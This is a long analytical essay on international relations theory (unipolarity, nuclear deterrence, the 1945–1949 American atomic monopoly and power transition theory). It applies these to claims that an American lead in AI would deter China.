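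During the Cold War, a minor power that Washington threatened could look to Moscow for protection, but after 1991 it had no one to turn to. Most such states accommodate the United States, but a few find the existing order intolerable, often because Washington backs their regional enemies. These states can't be sure what the United States will do next, so they try to arm themselves, preferably with nuclear weapons. The United States objects because a nuclear-armed opponent would be almost impossible to coerce or overthrow. The weaker state would probably lose a war, but it may still refuse to back down, because giving in would certainly leave it without the weapons it wanted. Washington then has a reason to attack before the weapons are ready.

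Wars can also start because a weak state misjudges what the leader will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 because he believed the United States would let him keep it. After the American-led coalition drove Iraq out, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

Monteiro expected such wars even when the United States only wants to preserve the existing order, because weak states can't know that it will stay satisfied. Trying to change the order by force makes the problem worse. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons. If the United States withdrew from the world instead, it would fight less, but Monteiro expected more wars among the states it left behind.

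### Thirteen years out of twenty-two

Monteiro counted four interstate wars that the United States fought after the Cold War: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003 to 2010. By his count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011. The total is correct, but Afghanistan alone accounts for 11 of the 13 years, and the Iraq war took place entirely within those 11.

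He compared this with earlier periods by counting "great power years," adding one for each year that each great power existed. The last row of the table uses his figures but divides the number of wars by calendar years instead.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
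| Wars involving great powers, per 100 great power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars involving great powers, per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so a war involving only one of them barely moved the average, whereas any American war after 1990 moves it a lot. Per calendar year, wars involving a great power were less frequent under unipolarity than before 1945, though still more frequent than during the Cold War. The count also isn't adjusted for the size of a war, so 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for less than three months, counts as much as 1916.

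Wohlforth (2012) replied that Monteiro's statistic was "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" He argued that the period since 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by wars, deaths or the risk to an average person. He added that well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from the long fights against insurgents in those two countries, which a theory about states does not obviously explain.

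But Wohlforth accepted Monteiro's main correction to his own theory. A wide gap in power explains why nobody challenges the leader, but it doesn't fully explain why the other major powers don't fight each other. Wohlforth conceded that peace among them also requires the United States to choose to provide security in the regions that matter most.

Their statistics are compatible, because Wohlforth measured how dangerous the world is and Monteiro measured how often its strongest state fights. But they disagreed about the future. Wohlforth thought the memory of Iraq might restrain the United States, as Korea and Vietnam had once led it to prefer proxy wars and covert operations. Monteiro expected the wars to continue as long as the United States remained dominant.

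### Whether American power caused the peace

Even if the decades after 1990 were unusually peaceful, American power may not have been the reason. In 2017, Fettweis found the foundations of that explanation "rather thin." He concluded that unipolarity probably coincided with the peace without causing it, and that the peace should long outlast American dominance. Mueller, in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, attributes international order mainly to a general aversion to war between states, which does not depend on the United States.

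The timing gives them some support. The strongest states stopped fighting one another in 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than four decades without a direct war. Nuclear weapons, a growing distaste for conquest, or both could explain this, and neither disappeared in 1991. The United States also cut its military spending substantially in the 1990s, and the world did not become more violent. A defender of Wohlforth can answer that his theory is about the gap in power, which widened because Russian spending fell much further.

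Fettweis's forecast has done badly so far. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of its conflict data, reports eight armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen conflicts of all kinds each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most conflicts that deadly since 1992. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people, although many died in civil wars, especially in Sudan. The Stockholm institute SIPRI classifies some cases differently and counts six conflicts between states in 2025, but it too found that the number had doubled in a year.

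Wohlforth's theory and Monteiro's concern different kinds of war, so it helps to separate them. These are the main examples since 1991.

| Who fought | Examples |
|---|---|
| The United States and another nuclear-armed state | None |
| Two other nuclear-armed states | India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2025 |
| The United States and a state without nuclear weapons | Iraq, 1991 and 2003; Yugoslavia, 1999; Afghanistan, 2001; Libya, 2011; Iran, 2025 and 2026 |
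| Another nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons | Russia and Ukraine; Israel and Iran |
| Two states without nuclear weapons | Cambodia and Thailand, 2025 |

No major power has fought the United States directly in 35 years, so Wohlforth's central prediction has held. But nuclear deterrence would also leave the first row empty, with or without American preponderance. The third row fits Monteiro's argument.

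The war in Ukraine is hard to reconcile with Wohlforth's claim that the leader's choice of side settles the outcome. The United States armed Ukraine against Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, but the war was still the world's deadliest in 2025, with at least 94,700 deaths by Uppsala's count. Washington kept its own forces out largely to avoid fighting a nuclear-armed Russia.

Whether the recent wars count against Wohlforth depends on whether the world was still unipolar when they began. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argued that it was, because the United States was less dominant than before but still well above China. In that case, American preponderance failed to prevent these wars. A reply published by the Cato Institute uses a lower standard for great powers, noting that scholars include Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan although each was far weaker than the strongest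 state of its time. If China already met that standard, the wars look more like the disorder Wohlforth expected once unipolarity ended. The theory is hard to refute if its defenders can attribute peace to unipolarity and war to its end.

### The war with Iran

In 2011 Monteiro wrote that Iran would probably keep pursuing a nuclear capability, and that the United States would probably oppose this, using force if necessary. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A much larger war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. The war killed thousands of people and upended energy markets, according to *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026).

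The case fits Monteiro's mechanism closely. Iran had long resisted an American-backed order in its region, and it had a nuclear program but no nuclear weapon. It had no great-power protector, since its partnership treaty with Russia, signed in January 2025, included no mutual defense commitment. The war also counts against Wohlforth's hope that the memory of Iraq would restrain Washington.

Still, this is one case, and Monteiro did not predict when a war would happen. Israel had its own reasons to attack, and a different American president might have decided otherwise. Monteiro claimed only that unipolarity gives states incentives to fight, so the war is evidence for his theory but does not show that the war was inevitable.

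The United States was far stronger than Iran, but it could neither deter Iran from resisting nor dictate the terms of the settlement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes an agreement that President Trump signed in June. It called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely, which AP called a major concession. The two sides left the future of the nuclear program to further talks. Iran could disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and reopening the strait was part of the bargain.

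### What an AI lead could deter

Anthropic claims that an American lead in AI would deter Chinese aggression. Wohlforth's theory gives this claim some support, but he described an advantage in every element of power that rivals could not hope to close for decades, while Anthropic hopes for a lead of only 12 to 24 months in one technology. A Chinese leader who expects to have today's American models in two years has a reason to wait and keep investing, and little reason to stop competing. A lead that AI itself kept widening would be closer to the one Wohlforth described, though it would also strengthen the motive for preventive war.

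A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. If AI could help the United States and Taiwan find and sink an invasion fleet, Beijing might conclude that an invasion would fail. To deter Beijing this way, the United States would need to be able to stop only one operation, not defeat China. Beijing would also have to believe that the systems work, which is hard to achieve if their effectiveness depends on secrecy.

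Monteiro's reasoning suggests more conflict for weaker states. If AI let American forces destroy a small country's air defenses in a day with almost no American casualties, governments on bad terms with Washington would have more to fear and a stronger motive to get nuclear weapons. Monteiro also thought that the accumulating losses and expense of wars might eventually persuade the United States to withdraw from some regions, and wars with less of both would weaken that pressure. If the lead were so large that Chinese technology offered no protection against American weapons, these governments would also lose the nearest thing they have to a sponsor.

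### Why nuclear retaliation sets a limit

A rival with nuclear weapons can deter a country with an AI lead of any size, unless AI can neutralize those weapons. The United States faced no prospect of nuclear retaliation between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb, but China now has several hundred warheads, including some on truck-mounted missiles and some on submarines. If even a few survived an American attack, China could destroy American cities, so it can deter the United States from trying to conquer it or overthrow its government.

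Suppose a rival has 300 warheads that can reach the United States. If a surprise US attack destroys 95 percent of them, 15 survive. If missile defenses then stop 80 percent of those, 3 get through. Both success rates would be extraordinary, and the United States would still lose up to three cities. If the attack instead destroyed 99.9 percent of the warheads and the defenses stopped 70 percent of the rest, the expected number getting through would be 0.09 (300 × 0.001 × 0.3), which is roughly a 9 percent chance of losing a city.

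Even this calculation is too optimistic because it treats each warhead separately, when failures would come in groups. If the attacker missed one submarine carrying 12 single-warhead missiles, the same defenses would let three or four missiles through.

To remove the threat of retaliation, AI would have to provide some combination of three difficult capabilities. It might process satellite, radar and undersea sensor data well enough to track every mobile launcher and submarine at once, so that American forces could destroy them before they fired. It might help intruders disable the rival's command system, so that no launch order got through. It might also make missile defense good enough to intercept any missiles that were still launched. Better software can't do all of this alone, since tracking submarines takes sensors in the right parts of the ocean, and interceptors have to be built in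 large numbers. Even after successful tests, the president would need to be nearly certain that everything would work together the first time, against an opponent who had been trying to prevent that.

China could respond by building more warheads and decoys, keeping more submarines at sea, or isolating its command system from outside networks. It could also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let local commanders fire if they lost contact with Beijing. Those last two measures would make a disarming strike less attractive but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

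In 2011 Monteiro listed among American advantages "a chance at a splendid nuclear first strike" against Russia, meaning an attack that would leave Russia unable to retaliate. He still counted Russia among the states that could deter the United States, so he evidently did not think a chance of success was enough to remove Russia's deterrent.

The same limit applies to the Chinese lead that Amodei fears. China could not safely try to conquer the United States while American submarines could still retaliate. A Chinese lead would be more dangerous to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan, whose safety depends on whether others would fight for it. The threat of retaliation also does little to prevent cyberattacks or political interference, since few governments would risk nuclear war over either.

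Monteiro thought that if the United States could disarm every other nuclear power, it might be able to control how all other states behaved abroad, and his theory would no longer apply. But if AI removed only China's ability to retaliate, China would become, in his terms, a minor power without a protector, like Iraq in 2003 or Iran in 2026. He would expect China to try to rebuild its deterrent by any means available, and the United States to consider attacking before China succeeded.

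## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States was thus alone for 49 months in having a weapon that many people thought decisive, about twice as long as the longest AI lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compares the present American position in AI to this period, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect.

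### Few bombs and a wrong forecast

The table lists how many bombs the United States had at the end of each year, according to the Department of Energy (1993), and the intelligence forecasts that Steury quotes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Year | American bombs | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | None yet |
| 1946 | 9 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
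| 1948 | 50 | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1949 | 170 | Same as in 1948 |

Very few people knew these totals. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

The bombs would not have won a war by themselves. In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assumed that every bomb would reach its target and estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee also concluded that the Soviet government would not surrender, most of its people would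 become more willing to fight, and its army could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

American officials were also wrong about how long the monopoly would last. In July 1948 analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely take five years to build a bomb, but it tested one 14 months later. The analysts had repeated their forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the test.

American analysts believed that uranium was the main bottleneck for the Soviet bomb program. The United States and Britain had taken control of most of the world's high-grade ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it, and prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore of its own. But Soviet engineers were already mining poorer deposits in the Urals.

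There was evidence of this at the time. By early 1947 a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for shipment east, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore. The analysts trusted the surveys even though the shipments implied a far larger program than the surveys suggested was possible.

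The Soviet test came 20 months after the date the Soviet government had set in 1946, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Two American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had come closer to the actual timing than the intelligence analysts. They warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

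### Who disarms first

The most ambitious plan American officials considered was to trade the monopoly for international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a United Nations agency that would own all the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread these plants across several countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages once the agency existed.

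President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. The version he presented in June 1946 threatened violators with swift punishment and denied the Soviet Union its usual veto in the Security Council. It also called for a survey of Soviet resources at the start. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that put disarmament before inspection.

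| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | Survey Soviet resources | Destroy all bombs within three months |
| Later step | United States gives up its bombs | Set up international controls |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| If the deal collapses halfway | United States has its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | United States has no bombs and the Soviet Union may be building some |

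The last row explains most of the disagreement. Each government had to consider its position if the other withdrew, and each plan left the government that proposed it safer. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the Soviet objection was reasonable. He said that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

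A fairer sequence might have helped. An earlier American proposal, which Secretary of State James Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945, would have let later stages begin before earlier ones were complete. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that under any sequence, inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have revealed the location of the Soviet program to American bomber crews.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The American and Soviet governments had already given up on agreement and were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

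### Eastern Europe and Berlin

American officials had hoped that the bomb would make Stalin easier to deal with. But when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945 to discuss the postwar settlement, the Soviets became more stubborn. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness." Holloway explains that Stalin feared any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Byrnes concluded that the bomb wasn't helping and turned to international control, which he had previously resisted.

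The monopoly did not loosen Stalin's hold on Poland or Romania, or prevent Communists from taking over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Nobody would have believed an American threat to destroy Moscow over the makeup of the Romanian government, and the Soviet army was already in Romania.

In June 1948 Soviet forces blocked the land routes into West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe the next month, as a sign that the United States might defend the region with atomic weapons. The planes lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb had not prevented the blockade, but it may have helped persuade Stalin not to shoot down the supply planes. He had other reasons to avoid a war, so it is hard to say how much the bombers influenced him.

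### The preventive-war debate

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favored using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could attack an enemy preparing an atomic strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman's attention, as Gentile describes in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), but the recommendation never became policy.

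The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control. Scholars still disagree about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, describes it as a conditional threat meant to prevent war, while Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, thinks Russell did support a form of preventive war.

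The public argument over preventive war was loudest after the monopoly had ended. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy after the Soviet test, considered war as one of four possible courses and recommended a rapid military buildup instead. That August, with American troops fighting in Korea, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace." Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, lost his job after recommending preventive war in an interview. Truman settled the matter in an address on September 1, saying "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war" and calling such war the weapon of dictators, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950).

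A Pentagon-hosted study, *Historical Trends on Preemption*, argues that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason for American restraint. There were also practical reasons. The United States had few bombs and did not know where to aim them, its public was tired of war, and the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe in response.

Overconfidence also helped keep the peace, because officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 saw no need to hurry. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good intelligence about the Soviet program could have made a strike more likely. The episode is therefore only weak evidence about how a leading state would behave if it expected an attack to succeed and knew its lead would soon end.

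### Two readings of the monopoly

On one reading, the United States gained little from its monopoly and missed the only chance to prevent an arms race. There is good evidence that it gained little diplomatically. Even the National Security Council conceded in *NSC 68* that atomic weapons alone could not improve the American position in the Cold War.

The second half is doubtful. Stalin ordered a crash program to build the bomb on August 20, 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and was hostile to foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up building a bomb. Summerscales notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that Oppenheimer put much of the blame on Moscow but also thought Washington should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of working through the United Nations. Direct talks might have produced a better plan, but the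 Americans would still have had to persuade Stalin to accept it.

The other reading is that the monopoly protected Western Europe while the region was weak. The United States had sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions. Holloway argues that the bomb gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, four months before the Soviet test. The officers who studied the bombing plan doubted that it would stop a Soviet advance, but deterrence only required Stalin to think that conquering France was not worth losing Moscow and Leningrad.

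Stalin may not have wanted to attack the West. CIA analysts consistently judged an attack unlikely, and the Soviet Union was still recovering from a devastating war. The bomb may therefore have mattered more for Western confidence than for Soviet plans. That would still be a benefit, since the United States might not have made the commitment without that confidence.

The Korean War offers a partial test, because it began ten months after the monopoly ended. Stalin had told North Korea in September 1949 not to attack the South, but he dropped the objection in January 1950. Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China influenced this change more than the Soviet bomb did. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until the end of December 1949. The end of the monopoly may have mattered more in Beijing, where officials who wanted to enter the war argued that their Soviet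 ally's bomb would deter an American atomic attack.

### Which options survived 1949

The United States could still defend Western Europe with atomic threats after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. At the end of that year, the United States had 170 bombs, while the Soviet Union had enough material for about three. *NSC 68* estimated that Moscow would need four or five years before it could launch a devastating surprise attack. A preventive war also remained possible for a while, though the likely losses rose with each Soviet bomb.

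Full international control stopped being an option in 1949. Eliminating every atomic bomb had until then required persuading one government to give up its own, but now two hostile governments would have to disarm together, each worried that the other had hidden a few. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the Soviet test ended any real prospect of a central atomic authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own the world's uranium or its reactors.

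The Soviet test also made restraint harder. In late 1949 Oppenheimer and the other scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed building a hydrogen bomb, but Truman approved it in January 1950, largely because of the test. American leaders had kept several options open for four years without knowing when they would lose them.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

Soviet scientists had considerable help in copying the bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed them secrets from inside the American project, and the US government published a semi-technical history that the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The Soviets still needed years to mine uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could run it almost at once if they had enough chips, and a rival can also narrow the gap through distillation. An AI lead is therefore easier to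 lose through theft than the atomic lead was. Control of advanced chips offers some protection, as control of uranium was supposed to, but the mistake over Soviet ore suggests that such controls may fail.

Another difference is that private companies own the leading AI models, whereas the US government owned the atomic bombs and could offer to give them up. Anthropic itself, for example, chose the more than 50 organizations that received early access to its Mythos model. To make an offer like Baruch's, Washington would first have to bind several competing companies, which would be giving up products that customers pay for.

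The Soviet Union crossed a clear threshold in August 1949, when it tested its first atomic bomb. The explosion left radioactive traces, and American intelligence had reported them to Truman by September 9, according to the History News Network. AI, by contrast, improves continuously. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, but by then the company would have something better. Such a lead could last for many years even if each advantage was brief. It could also end unnoticed, because a company or government could keep its model secret, and there would be no radioactive traces to detect.

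Extra nuclear weapons also add little once each side can survive an attack and retaliate, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A country that had caught up in AI might therefore have no reason to slow down.

The largest difference may be that AI is useful short of war. In London, Byrnes could only hope that the Soviet delegation had the atomic bomb in mind. A government with better AI can use it to raise productivity, break into a rival's networks or choose targets in a limited war, as American forces did in Iran. That should give it more leverage in ordinary disputes than Truman had. But Ferguson points out that although AI helped American forces find targets quickly, it did not give them a good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz.

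A rival also has more reason to fear an advantage that the leader uses every day. Ferguson argues that unless Xi Jinping trusts the United States to show the restraint it showed in the late 1940s, China might act first, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip factories. Stalin had similar leverage because the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe however many bombs the Americans had.

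## Power transition theory: near-equality and discontent

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 changed little by the standards of power transition theory, which measures a country's power mainly by the size of its economy. The Soviet economy was then about a third as large as the American one. On this reasoning, Moscow would be too weak to fight for world leadership until it had nearly closed that gap, and it never did.

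The political scientist A.F.K. Organski proposed power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that equality makes a major war possible, whereas many scholars at the time believed that states of roughly equal strength deter one another and so keep the peace. When one state is far ahead, weaker states know they would lose a war against it, and it can get most of what it wants without fighting. Wohlforth reached a similar conclusion about American preponderance four decades later, but Organski was more interested in how preponderance ends.

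### The hierarchy of states

Organski pictured the world as a pyramid. A University of Hawaii summary of later work on the theory puts a dominant state at the top, then great powers that could become its rivals, then middle powers that matter mainly in their own regions. The dominant state set up the existing order to suit itself and shares the benefits with its allies. Rauch, in *Beyond Peace and War* (2015), adds that the dominant state can work through international organizations in which it and its allies have more than their share of the votes. In the International Monetary Fund, for example, the United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone.

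Some states get little from this order, or believe they get less than they deserve. The dominant state can ignore a weak country's complaints more easily than those of a great power whose economy is growing faster than its own.

In this theory, a country's power is its national output (population times productivity) multiplied by its *political capacity*, or how well its government can use the country's resources. Organski and Jacek Kugler used political capacity in *The War Ledger* (1980) to help explain how North Vietnam could outlast much richer opponents.

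Suppose country A has 100 million people who each produce $50,000 a year, and country B has 400 million who each produce $8,000. B's output is 64 percent of A's. If output per person in B rises to $10,000, B reaches 80 percent, the usual threshold for parity. But if the share of output that B's government can mobilize is only three-quarters of the share A's can, B still has 60 percent of A's power.

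A poor country with a very large population is therefore likely to become powerful once it industrializes. Organski predicted in 1958 that China would do so. Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he was much more cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

### Why a rising power alone is not enough

In power transition theory, a challenger needs both the opportunity to fight for a new order, which comes from parity with the dominant state, and a motive, which is dissatisfaction with the existing order. People often reduce the theory to a warning that rising powers start wars. Layne, for instance, wrote that ascending powers have always challenged the dominant state and that the challenge has usually ended in war. Rauch objects that this is wrong both as history and as an account of the theory.

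| | Challenger far behind | Challenger near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Peace, and support for the order | Peaceful overtaking |
| Dissatisfied | Complaints, but no major war | High risk of major war |

The left-hand column matters most for the argument about an American lead in AI. The theory predicts no major war over the international order as long as the leader is far ahead, even if the challenger is bitterly unhappy with that order. It does not rule out smaller wars of the kind Monteiro described.

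Supporters disagree about how strictly to read the table. Some treat parity and dissatisfaction as necessary for a major war, while others think each only makes war more likely (Greve and Levy 2017, *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*). If the second group is right, discontent adds some risk of war even when the challenger is well behind.

### Testing the theory

Organski and Kugler ran the best-known test of the theory in *The War Ledger*. They paired the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975, compared each pair's national outputs over periods of roughly 20 years, and checked whether the pair fought a major war.

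| Balance between the two states | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All five wars came when one state was overtaking the other. If overtaking were unrelated to war, the chance of all five falling in such periods would be about 1.6 percent. But half of the overtakings were peaceful, so even on these figures overtaking does not guarantee war.

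The 20 cases also provide less evidence than they appear to. The five cases of war come from only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Steve Chan, Jack Levy agrees with Chan that the first two do not belong. None of the countries that fought them was trying to challenge Britain or the global order. Without them, the test depends on the two world wars, which were closely connected.

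The table also leaves out dissatisfaction, so it doesn't show whether the five peaceful overtakings happened without war because the rising state was content, as the theory would predict, or for some other reason.

Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama repeated Organski and Kugler's test in 1988 with a broader index of national power and a larger set of great powers, going back to 1816. They found that power transitions predicted war among great powers in general, whereas Organski and Kugler had found the pattern only among the strongest.

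Woosang Kim, in articles published between 1989 and 1992, argued that researchers should count allies' power too. A challenger with half the leader's power may be a serious threat if it has strong allies and the leader has none. Kim adjusted each side's power for the help it could expect from allies. He found that great powers were most likely to fight when the two sides were about equal, but did not find that overtaking itself mattered. If he is right, an American lead over China depends partly on whether Japan and Europe would side with Washington.

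In 1996 Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tested both of the theory's conditions. They defined parity as a challenger having at least 80 percent of the dominant state's power, and they treated a challenger as committed to change if its military spending was growing unusually fast compared with the dominant state's. They studied South America as well as the great powers, reasoning that a region can have its own small pyramid, with a dominant state and challengers. In both settings, parity and military buildups each made war more likely.

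A military buildup is a poor measure of discontent, because a government that likes the existing order may still arm itself when a neighbor does. Greve and Levy find problems with the other common measures too. One compares the challenger's alliances with the leader's, on the assumption that states with similar allies have similar interests, but friendly states don't always sign treaties. Another uses the interest rate a government pays, since costly borrowing holds back development and could cause resentment. But lenders may also charge more because they expect a war, so the rate may partly reflect the same risk of war it is supposed to predict.

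Greve and Levy studied one case, the war between Japan and China in 1894 and 1895. Japan had several earlier crises with China over Korea, but it decided on war only after catching up in power. Its leaders resented a regional order centered on China and wanted European governments to recognize Japan as an equal. Both of the theory's conditions, near-equality and discontent, were present, though Japan also had more ordinary economic and security reasons to want China out of Korea.

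Sample (2018), in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction*, uses a statistical test to study where dissatisfaction comes from. She separates two effects of economic growth that earlier work had treated as one. Growth changes a state's power, which can bring it into conflict with others, but it also makes the state richer, which tends to make it more satisfied. Territorial disputes tend to make states less satisfied. Her evidence from pairs of states between 1950 and 2001 supported both claims. The period included no war between a dominant state and a challenger for world leadership, so the results are about conflict more generally.

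### Who attacks, and when

Organski originally thought the challenger would start the war before overtaking the leader. In 1980, he and Kugler concluded that the challenger attacked afterward. In 2000, Ronald Tammen and colleagues, who also support the theory, reported that war became more likely before the overtaking and less likely after it.

A state that is still weaker but growing faster has good reason not to attack, since waiting improves its chance of winning. Levy quotes Deng Xiaoping's advice on this point that China should "bide its time." The declining leader, however, may prefer to fight while it is still ahead. Tammen and colleagues thought a leader would avoid this because breaking its own rules would alienate its allies. Levy finds that unpersuasive and doubts that norms and allies would be a declining leader's main concern.

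DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, had already identified this as a weak point. They applied a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, under which a research program is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and degenerating if they only explain away failures. They judged power transition research to be generally progressive, citing Lemke's extension of it to regional hierarchies, but they saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of who starts the war, when, and why.

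J. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to the 2020 roundtable, replies that these are details. He argues that the theory's core claim is only that parity makes war more likely, and that the evidence keeps confirming it. That claim is easier to defend but less useful to a government, because it leaves open which side usually attacks. The leader should strengthen its defenses if the challenger usually attacks first, but if the leader usually does, the main danger is its own fear.

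Another objection is that states should nearly always be able to settle their disputes peacefully. Kim and Morrow argued in 1992 that states press for changes whenever they expect to gain. If everyone can see that a state is growing stronger, others will grant its demands little by little, and its grievances will never build up enough to cause a major war. For the theory to work, something must interrupt this process, such as a leader that refuses to make concessions or a shift in power that other states fail to notice.

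Lebow and Valentino (2009) make the broadest attack in *Lost in transition*. They argue that no state in modern history has been able to arrange the international system to suit itself at the other major powers' expense for any length of time, so the pyramid hardly ever existed. They also argue that power transitions have been rare and usually peaceful, and that different rates of economic growth seldom caused them. Transitions more often resulted from wars than caused them. The Second World War, for example, left Germany in ruins and the Soviet Union the second most powerful state in the world.

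This last point is a problem for any test that only looks for transitions and wars close together in time. It is less of a problem for a test in which one state catches up before the war starts, as Japan did with China. Lebow and Valentino also set a high standard for hegemony. The United States after 1945 could not dictate Soviet policy, but it did shape the rules under which most of the world traded and borrowed.

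### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The version of the theory that most politicians know is the "Thucydides Trap," from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He named it after the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that Athens's growing power, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison counted 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war.

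The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990. Twelve of the 14 cases before 1945 ended in war, and neither of the two cases since then has. Two cases are too few to establish a new pattern, but all 12 wars began before any country had nuclear weapons.

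Levy notes in DiCicco and colleagues that Allison's list also mixes contests for global leadership with contests for regional leadership, and that Allison did not analyze the two separately. Some of the cases would not qualify under Organski's rules. The Japanese economy was about a fifth the size of America's when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the Soviet economy never reached 80 percent of the American one.

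Researchers may also overlook cases in which one power overtook another peacefully, because historians remember wars better. Twelve wars in 16 cases is 75 percent. If the list had missed 14 peaceful cases, the rate would be 12 in 30, or 40 percent.

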